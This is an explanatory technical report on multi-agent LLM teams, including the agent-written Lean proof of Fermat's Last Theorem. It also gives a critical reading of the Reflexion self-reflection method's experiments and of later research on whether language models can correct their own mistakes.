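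The groups had at most four agents, and the models date from 2025. If the 45% rule holds, newer models should gain less from groups on these same benchmarks and more on harder ones. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found that groups helped less as models improved. They also cite a comparison in which debate between agents didn't reliably beat asking one model repeatedly and taking its most common answer. In *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest pattern that could work.

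### Teams against separate attempts

A cooperating group should also beat the best result from the same number of agents working alone. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Their agents had no assigned roles and communicated through a shared folder of files, so one agent's discovery could help the others while they were still working.

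On ARC-AGI-3, a test with unfamiliar problems, a team of agents solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working separately. Thirty-three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0% of the tasks as a team and 4.6% working separately. The team's advantage grew with its size, and teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could. These results fit the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, since the baseline was so low.

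The result held on two research problems. The first was packing irregular shapes made of squares as tightly as possible. Four communicating copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four separate copies. The second was writing the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got the program down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human solution.

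Park, Kontonis and colleagues found that agents may do better working separately when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. Both research problems have a clear measure, since a program can calculate how tightly the shapes fit or how many bytes a file contains. An agent can therefore check immediately whether another agent's idea is worth copying.

Anthropic's test on software security gave a less clear result. In it, 45 agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, discussed their work on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million. Separate agents, each assigned one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million. However, about half of the team's discoveries were in places where the separate agents had not been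 told to look. Excluding those discoveries lowers the team's rate to about 4.9, which Anthropic calls comparable. The team found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found.

Larger teams also use more tokens in total. For web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use per agent measures efficiency, not the quality of the finished application.

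### Whether expert roles help

CAMEL didn't test whether assigning its models professions, such as stock trader and programmer, improved their answers, because it didn't compare them with a pair that had no assigned professions.

Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game and compared different ways of organising the teams. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the types of team, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad, so the test can't rule out a benefit on easier tasks. The prompts also divided up the work without telling any agent that it was an expert.

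The choice of model made a larger difference. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed nearly 900 and 1,000 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. These results are consistent with the prediction in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that models trained to cooperate would replace systems built from elaborate prompts.

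Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev by making its roles clearer, which suggests that it helps to define who is responsible for what. None of these experiments shows whether it also helps to call the model a stock trader.

### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete version of the proof that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write it in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced 13 million lines of code, using about six billion output tokens.

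One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the project, and his only mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities, such as getting a particular theorem done soon. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Peng's team moved it to Prove2Me, which he had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes Prove2Me's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could see which statements still needed a proof, search for reusable results, and work on separate files in parallel.

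*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run that used neither Prove2Me nor a human director. It had one lead agent and 999 helpers. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes, and submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked them. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first run, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

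The second team had important help from the first. It started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones) and 47 smaller results that the earlier agents had already proved. It also ran on a newer model. The savings therefore can't be credited to the larger team or the simpler tools. Zhang and colleagues call the run a toy experiment.

Neither run included a comparison with a single agent on the same token budget, so they don't show that a team is more efficient. They do show the value of parallel work for a job this large. The second run used about two billion output tokens, which would take one agent about 230 days to write at an assumed 100 tokens per second.

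### Why a proof can be divided

A theorem has an exact statement, so an agent can use it without reading its proof. This lets agents keep separate contexts with little loss of information. Lean also rejects any proof with a gap, so one agent's false step can't pass unnoticed into another's work. This check doesn't depend on a second copy of the same model, which might make the same mistake. The shared list of unproved statements helps agents avoid duplicating work.

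Lean can't check whether a definition means what its author intended, so the agents checked each other's statements, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. A bad definition could have wasted a lot of work, but it couldn't have made the final result false, because a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Lean's standard mathematics library. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the same theorem, also compiled and checked the proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

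CAMEL's pair of models had few of these advantages. They took turns, so no work happened in parallel, and both read the whole conversation, so their contexts weren't separate. The AI user could review the assistant's code but couldn't run it. OWL, a later system from the same group, has a planner that divides a task and workers with tools that carry out the parts. That is closer to the teams of 2026, though dividing the work still requires a way to check each part. For CAMEL's trading bot, a few simple tests of the code could have provided that check.

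## Reflexion: retrying a task with written lessons

Reflexion builds such a check into the agent. The program evaluates each attempt, and the model writes a lesson only after a failure. Shinn and colleagues revised their paper several times between March and October 2023, and it appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The actor, the evaluator and the lesson

The design has three parts. The actor is an LLM, or an agent built on one, that attempts the task. The evaluator scores the attempt, and can be another LLM, a simple rule or a comparison with the correct answer. The self-reflection model is an LLM that reads the attempt and its score and writes the lesson. For trial *t*, the program computes

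τₜ = A(task, mem)

rₜ = E(τₜ)

sₜ = R(τₜ, rₜ, mem)

Here *A*, *E* and *R* are the actor, the evaluator and the self-reflection model. τₜ is the full record of trial *t*, rₜ is its score, sₜ is the new lesson, and mem is the list of lessons so far. The program adds sₜ to mem, resets the task and starts again, until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. It keeps up to three of the latest lessons for household tasks and question answering, and only the latest one for programming. In programming, the next prompt also includes the previous draft and its test results.

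In one of the paper's examples, from the household game ALFWorld, the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, the actor searches the drawers and then reaches desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp. It takes the mug and then plans to search for a lamp, even though it has just seen one. It moves to desk 2, where there is no lamp, and tries twice to use one. Each time the game responds that nothing happens, and the trial fails.

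The model then writes a lesson that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp is on desk 1, and that the agent will go there first in the next trial. The program resets the room and adds the lesson to the prompt. In the second trial, the actor goes to desk 1, takes the mug and switches on the lamp, completing the task in three actions.

Shinn and colleagues present this as a correction of the agent's plan, but the lesson's diagnosis is doubtful. The actor's mistake was leaving the desk where the lamp stood. The order of the search wasn't the problem, since the actor still took the mug before using the lamp in the successful trial. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, which helped because the reset room had the same layout.

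### Why "verbal reinforcement learning" is an analogy

In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task, receives a reward and changes so that it will earn more reward in future. A common method adjusts the weights θ of a neural network by

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where J(θ) is the average reward the network earns with those weights, the gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which J rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Reflexion never changes θ. If π(a | c) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in context *c*, Reflexion only adds text to *c*.

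Shinn and colleagues call their method "verbal" reinforcement and compare a lesson to a gradient, because both turn a reward into a direction for improvement. A lesson can be more specific than a reward, for example by identifying which of thirty actions in a failed household trial was the mistake. People can also read a lesson, and writing one requires no access to the model's weights. But a lesson is the model's guess about the cause of a failure, whereas a gradient is calculated from the rewards. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

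The analogy is also weak because an update to a model's weights affects every later task, while Reflexion uses a lesson only when it retries the task that produced it. A Reflexion agent starts its 134th household task with no lessons from the first 133. As *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) points out, an agent can therefore fix a mistake in one task and repeat it in the next.

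### The experiments and their feedback

The experiments differ in their source of feedback and in whether the baseline could also retry. It could in the household and question-answering tests, but in the programming tests it submitted its first draft.

| Test | Source of the feedback | Baseline retried? | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | The game reports success; a rule or a model detects failure | Yes | about 75% | 97% |
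| HotpotQA, 100 questions (ReAct, GPT-4) | Exact match with the answer key | Yes | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests the model wrote | No | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | Tests the model wrote | No | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | Tests the model wrote | No | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | Tests the model wrote | No | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode Hard, 40 Python problems | Tests the model wrote | No | 7.5% | 15.0% |

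MBPP is another set of short programming exercises. Rust is a programming language whose compiler gives detailed error messages. LeetCode Hard consists of difficult problems released after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent doubled its score there by solving six problems instead of three.

### Household tasks

The actor in ALFWorld was a ReAct agent running on GPT-3. The game signals when a task is complete but not when it has failed, so the program had to decide when to stop and write a lesson. One version used a language model to make this decision. The other used a rule that ended the trial if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials.

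The baseline ran under the same conditions but started each new trial without a lesson. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished about 22 points lower. This is the best comparison in the paper, because extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. The agent often failed by acting as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. Lessons eliminated almost all of these failures, while the baseline's rate stayed at 22%.

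The 130 tasks are those the agent completed in at least one of 12 trials, so the figure isn't its chance of completing a task on a given attempt. Some of the gain probably came from remembering where things were in a particular room. Shinn and colleagues say memory helps when there are too many surfaces and containers to search, because the agent can spread the search over several trials. Under a limit of 30 actions, knowing where the lamp is can make an otherwise impossible task easy. Such a lesson helps only if the program can reset the task exactly, which is easy in a game but not after an agent has sent an email.

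### Questions with an answer key

On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues tested ReAct agents that could search Wikipedia, and models that reasoned step by step, either from memory or with the relevant passages in the prompt. Feedback came from the answer key, and the program retried each question until it answered correctly or failed three times in a row. Across three OpenAI models, Reflexion raised the scores of the ReAct agents and the models given passages by 12 to 25 points.

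The paper describes the agent as correcting its mistakes without access to the right answer. The agent never sees the answer key, but being told that an answer is wrong can reveal a great deal. One published question asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model first answers Doherty, and the program marks this as incorrect. In the second trial, the model credits both men with seven bands but concludes that Craig has been in more, which is marked correct. Because there were only two possible answers, someone who knew nothing about music could also have chosen Craig after being told that Doherty was wrong.

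The program also doesn't retry correct answers, so the model can't replace them with wrong ones. Without an answer key, a model may reconsider an answer that was right. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that prompting models to reflect on HotpotQA questions often lowered accuracy when most of their candidate answers were already correct.

An ablation gives better evidence that the lessons themselves helped. One version of the agent received the full record of its last attempt, and another received the same record plus a written lesson. Both were told whether their answers were correct. The version with the lesson scored 8 percentage points higher on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the result is encouraging but needs repeating.

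Shinn and colleagues also report that when the baselines failed a question the first time, they never solved it on a retry. This is surprising because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets their answers vary between attempts. If a model had even a 5% chance of correctly answering each of 60 failed questions on a single retry, it would have only about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting none right.

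A later test with GPT-4o-mini did not reproduce this result. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to five attempts at each of 100 HotpotQA questions. Its score rose from 36% to 50% without lessons, compared with 49% for an agent that used them. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks from the original paper, agents given six trials solved 76.1% with lessons and 74.6% without. The model and the number of trials differ from those of 2023, so these figures don't refute the original gains, but they show that plain retries can improve scores much more than the 2023 results suggested.

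### Several drafts, one submission

For programming tasks, the model first writes a set of tests from the problem description. The program discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six. It then runs a draft solution against them. If every test passes, the program submits the draft. Otherwise, the model writes a lesson and a new draft.

The benchmark's hidden tests grade only the final submission, so the result still counts as pass@1. This rule is reasonable because programmers test their code before they hand it in, and a user who receives one program cares only whether it works.

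The comparison is still unfair, even though submissions are counted fairly. GPT-4's 80% on HumanEval comes from one draft submitted without testing, so Reflexion's 11-point advantage combines the effects of the tests, the extra drafts and the lessons. A useful control would have let GPT-4 write the same number of independent drafts and submit the first one that passed its own tests. The paper compares Reflexion with CodeT, an earlier method that used self-written tests to choose between programs, but CodeT's 65.8% came from GPT-3.5.

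Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that Reflexion's score also departs from the standard test by covering only 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Shinn and colleagues left out three problems that had no example tests, and they didn't report the omission. This matters little, since the score would still be about 89% if the agent had failed all three. The more serious doubt is that plain GPT-4 scored higher than Reflexion when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues reran the test with costs controlled.

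### Why the score fell on MBPP

The quality of self-written tests limits how much they can help. Suppose the task is to find the median of a list, and the model writes tests that use only lists of odd length. A program that mishandles only lists of even length will pass them all, and the agent will submit it. A test can also be wrong, in which case a correct program fails and the model writes a lesson about a fault that doesn't exist.

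Shinn and colleagues measured how often both errors occurred.

| Benchmark | Wrong programs, as a share of those that passed the model's tests | Correct programs, as a share of those that failed them | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 1% | 40% | +10.9 points |
| HumanEval, Rust | 13% | 37% | +8.0 points |
| MBPP, Python | 16% | 59% | −3.0 points |
| MBPP, Rust | 16% | 51% | +4.5 points |

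The Reflexion paper attributes the poor result on MBPP in Python to incorrect programs that passed the model's own tests. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent often stopped retrying too early.

This explains why Reflexion had little to gain on MBPP, but it doesn't fully explain why it scored below plain GPT-4. If a wrong first draft passes the tests, the agent submits it, but plain GPT-4 would have submitted the same draft. To score lower, the agent must either start with worse drafts or turn correct drafts into wrong ones. The Rust version of MBPP had the same 16% error rate, yet Reflexion gained 4.5 points there.

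Faulty tests that reject correct programs are a likely additional cause. The table makes it possible to estimate how common they were. If *q* is the share of submitted programs that passed the model's tests, the accuracy on MBPP in Python should be

0.84q + 0.59(1 − q) = 0.77

which gives *q* = 0.72. About 28% of the submissions therefore failed the model's own tests, although 59% of those were correct. On roughly one problem in six, the agent ended with a correct program that its tests had rejected. The same calculation for HumanEval gives about one in twenty. These programs survived, but each rejection leads the model to try to repair code that already works, and some of those repairs may have broken it.

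Shinn and colleagues consider this error less harmful, because the model may notice that the test is wrong and keep its program. They don't report how often that happened. They also don't report how much the scores varied between runs, so some of the 3-point loss may be due to chance.

### Four Rust problems

Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the lessons in turn to see what each contributed, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. All four versions they compared used GPT-4.

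| Version | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one draft | 30 | 60% |
| Lessons without tests | 26 | 52% |
| Tests without lessons | 30 | 60% |
| Tests and lessons | 34 | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a draft was correct and had to edit the program in every round. Shinn and colleagues conclude that these edits damaged working code. This fits later research on models that try to correct themselves without outside feedback. With tests but no lessons, the agent found errors, yet its repairs didn't raise the score. Shinn and colleagues conclude that trial-and-error debugging without reflection is ineffective on harder programming tasks.

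That is a strong conclusion to draw from four problems. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* problems is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. The difference between 68% and 60% is 8 points, only slightly more than one standard error.

Because all versions attempted the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would be more precise. The paper doesn't give those results, but in the best possible case, the full agent would have solved all 30 problems that the version without lessons solved, plus four more. If lessons made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four problems, and the chance of the same version solving all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. Even in this case, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

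In the ablation, the agent solved eight more problems with both lessons and tests than with lessons alone, which is some evidence that it needs tests. The ablation is much weaker evidence that the agent needs lessons once it has tests, which is the claim that distinguishes Reflexion from ordinary debugging.

### The null results

Shinn and colleagues report two experiments in which the method made no difference. One used WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. They tried 100 requests and stopped after four trials, because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its lessons weren't helpful. They suggest that the site's search engine requires more varied and precise queries than Wikipedia does, and that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of exploration.

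The other null result involved StarChat-beta, a small open model that solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion. This result is the most carefully repeated measurement in the paper's tables, averaged over eight runs with a standard deviation of at most half a point. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only stronger models can write useful corrections.

The WebShop failure was not permanent. Bai and colleagues gave three 2026 models six trials on each of 100 shopping tasks and compared Reflexion with retries without memory.

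| Model | Retries without lessons | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% |

The gain for GPT-5.4 nano is well beyond chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 25 points, so whether lessons help with shopping seems to depend on the model as well as the task. In one failure that Bai and colleagues describe, a lesson kept the agent pursuing the wrong approach through all six trials, while an agent without lessons tried a different product and succeeded on its second trial.

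Later summaries often leave out Reflexion's null results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its HumanEval score as 91% against a baseline of 67%, and concludes that written self-critique can substitute for weight updates when an agent makes repeated attempts. The 67% is OpenAI's figure for GPT-4, which is lower than the baseline in the Reflexion paper. *Evolution of AI in Education* (2025) credits Reflexion with state-of-the-art performance in decision-making, reasoning and programming. Neither summary mentions WebShop, StarChat-beta or the lower score on MBPP.

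### Equal budgets and new tasks

None of the 2023 experiments gave the baseline the same number of tokens as Reflexion. Even where both could retry, Reflexion made extra calls to write its lessons and used longer prompts to include them. Later tests with matched budgets often found a smaller advantage or none. For example, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found that small coding models did at least as well when they started afresh as when they reflected on a failed program.

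Written lessons can still reduce the number of attempts needed when the feedback is specific. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms for optimisation problems, and a judge explains why a solution failed. Of the 119 problems that agents failed on the first attempt, one retry with reflection solved 94, while one fresh attempt solved 67. By the tenth attempt, the gap had shrunk to seven problems. Reflection would therefore most benefit an agent limited to one or two retries.

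The 2023 paper also didn't test whether a lesson from one task helps with another. In his June 2023 talk, *Verbal RL via Self-Reflection*, Shinn listed transfer learning only as a direction for further work. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes later systems that do reuse lessons across tasks, including ExpeL, which extracts insights from successful and failed attempts, and ReasoningBank. The content of a lesson matters more when it is reused, because advice that suits one task may be wrong for the next. For example, knowing where a lamp is in one house doesn't help an agent find a lamp in another.

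### When the lesson is wrong

Shinn and colleagues didn't measure how often their agents' lessons were correct, and one of their examples contains bad advice. In it, the agent has to name the best-known role that an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* played in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. In the first trial, the agent looks up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film, and gives his role. The lesson it writes afterward is to look up Gorden Kaye. The agent succeeds in the second trial because it looks up a different actor, Sam Kelly.

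Shinn and colleagues released the logs of their experiments, so others could check the lessons on a larger scale. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined one set of ALFWorld runs in which 50 tasks had each produced at least one lesson. In 16 of those tasks, at least half of the later lessons were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 lessons from those 16 tasks named the object that the task required. In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave. The program showed the agent the correct task at the start of every trial.

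Repeated lessons could be a result of difficult tasks rather than a cause of failure. To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before each trial. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken seven and eight trials with lessons. It failed the other 14 within ten trials. The paper lists how many trials each of those 14 took with lessons but also counts none of them as solved, so it is unclear whether memory had helped or hurt there. The two solved tasks suggest that wrong lessons can do harm, but they are too few to estimate how often.

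Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that only reports success or failure, because the model then has to guess which step went wrong. They changed the program to extract the failed actions from the record and put them in the prompt for the lesson. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from zero to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in every lesson and solved two, so a correct lesson wasn't enough when the agent couldn't carry out the task.

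The same problem occurs in agents that keep notes for longer. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a game-playing agent had recorded the false belief that it must throw blocks to build a tower, when it could place them instead. Erasing that belief from its notes significantly raised its tower-building score.

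## Whether models can correct themselves without outside feedback

An agent is more likely to write a useful lesson when it has good evidence of what went wrong. Research on self-correction often mixes up three situations that provide different evidence. Oracle feedback is based on the correct answer. With imperfect external evidence, the model sees a failed test or a tool's error message, which may be incomplete or misleading. In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets only its own first answer and a request to check it.

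*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment as correction with oracle feedback, and its games and programming tasks as correction with external tools. Reflexion's main results therefore don't show that a model can find its own mistakes unaided. The experiment that came closest to checking this was the Rust version in which the model had lessons but no tests, and it scored lower than a single draft.

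### How a second look can lower the score

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it fixes 6 errors and spoils 9 right answers.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 61 | 9 | 70 |
| Wrong at first | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

The score falls from 70 to 67 because the model corrects 6 of its 30 wrong answers (20%) but spoils 9 of its 70 right ones (13%). With oracle feedback, the program would send only the wrong answers back for review, and the same six corrections would raise the score to 76.

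Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A) · r − A · h

Here *A* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and *h* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Review raises accuracy only if *h* is less than r(1 − A)/A. For a model that corrects 20% of its wrong answers, this limit is 8.6% if its initial accuracy is 70%, but only about 1% if it is 95%.

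### The evidence from 2023 and 2024

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same review procedure with and without oracle labels. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonSenseQA), and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion paper, which the models had to answer from memory.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two reviews, with oracle labels | Two reviews, without labels |
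|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Self-correction raised every score when it used labels showing the correct answers, and lowered every score when it didn't. Without labels, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options there often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems can push it towards another option. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised its score above that of its first answers.

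Even the gains with labels are weak evidence of self-correction. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so after a wrong answer, trying two of the remaining four at random would find the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its work. It would raise GPT-4 to 91%, well above the 85.5% it actually reached.

Huang and colleagues also found that an apparent correction by Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, came from instructions that the model should have received at the start. The test asks for text that includes a given list of words. In their rerun with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

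They also compared majority voting among repeated answers with a debate between copies of GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, with nine responses each, voting scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%. They did not directly compare voting with a single model reviewing its own work, but the single-model scores appear low beside those for voting. With two reviews, GPT-3.5 used five calls and scored 74.7%, while a vote among three answers from a slightly older version scored 82.5%.

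### Repairing code at an equal budget

External evidence is easier to get for code. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, gave models the full set of tests for each problem, so there was no doubt about whether a program had failed. The researchers compared repair with writing the same number of new programs.

On APPS, a set of programming problems that includes competition questions, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how it divided its attempts between first drafts and repairs. With ten first drafts and one repair of each, it solved 5% more problems than with 20 fresh drafts. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh drafts. A varied set of first drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. Reflexion is closer to the less successful arrangement, because it starts from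 a single draft and keeps repairing it.

The hard part of repairing a program was explaining why it failed. When people wrote the explanations in place of GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Weaker models also repaired more of their programs when a stronger model explained the errors.

Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a survey of work up to May 2024. They found no convincing case in which prompting alone let a model correct itself, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Correction also worked with reliable external feedback or after large-scale training.

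### How training made checking part of the answer

In 2023, a program usually had to ask the model for a review. Later "reasoning models" write out a long line of working before they answer, and they often check it and go back without a prompt. Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives a reward *R* of 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. A common method called GRPO then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

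Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training changes the model's weights to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failed ones less likely. If the model succeeded because it noticed a mistake and started again, it becomes more likely to notice mistakes and start again on other problems. The answer key is needed only during training.

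Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. He placed the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and let the model continue. His "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but 20% of the same errors in its own answer, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model of 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

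Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to train ordinary chat models, which are polished answers that rarely include a mistake and its correction. He counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often come before a correction. The median was zero per example in the ordinary training sets he examined, but 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spots of the 14 models by 89% on average, so the models evidently already had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

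A model with a small blind spot can still miss many errors. One small reasoning model recovered from 49% of realistic mathematical errors whether they were presented as its own or as someone else's, so it had almost no blind spot but still missed about half the errors. Tsui also inserted most of the errors himself. When he took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

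*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what reasoning models do after reaching an answer. Across eight models and five sets of mathematics problems, over 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checks used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on solutions that contained different amounts of checking. Training on the most checking raised scores by about four points compared with training on the least, but almost all of the gain came from better first answers. This doesn't contradict Tsui's results, because Kang and colleagues counted only checks made after a complete answer. If a model corrected a mistake before then, the correction counted as part of a better first answer.

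### Second looks in 2026

For newer models, a separate review often helps, and it helps most where checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested such a review on SAT puzzles, which ask for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning test.

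| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, after review | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

On the SAT puzzles, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with a vote among the same number of answers, so their results don't show that review is the best use of the extra calls.

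Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights on three benchmarks and found that accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell most often on yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 20 of 28 cases. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, because only 17% of its first answers were right. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models fixed their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are harder to fix.

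The most recent test gave hard-to-check questions to models close to the current best. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected 248 research-project decisions in which a senior researcher had overruled an AI agent. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, read each project's files and chose between the agent's plan and the researcher's. Each model then reconsidered its choice twice. It could read more files but was not told whether it was right.

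| Stage | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

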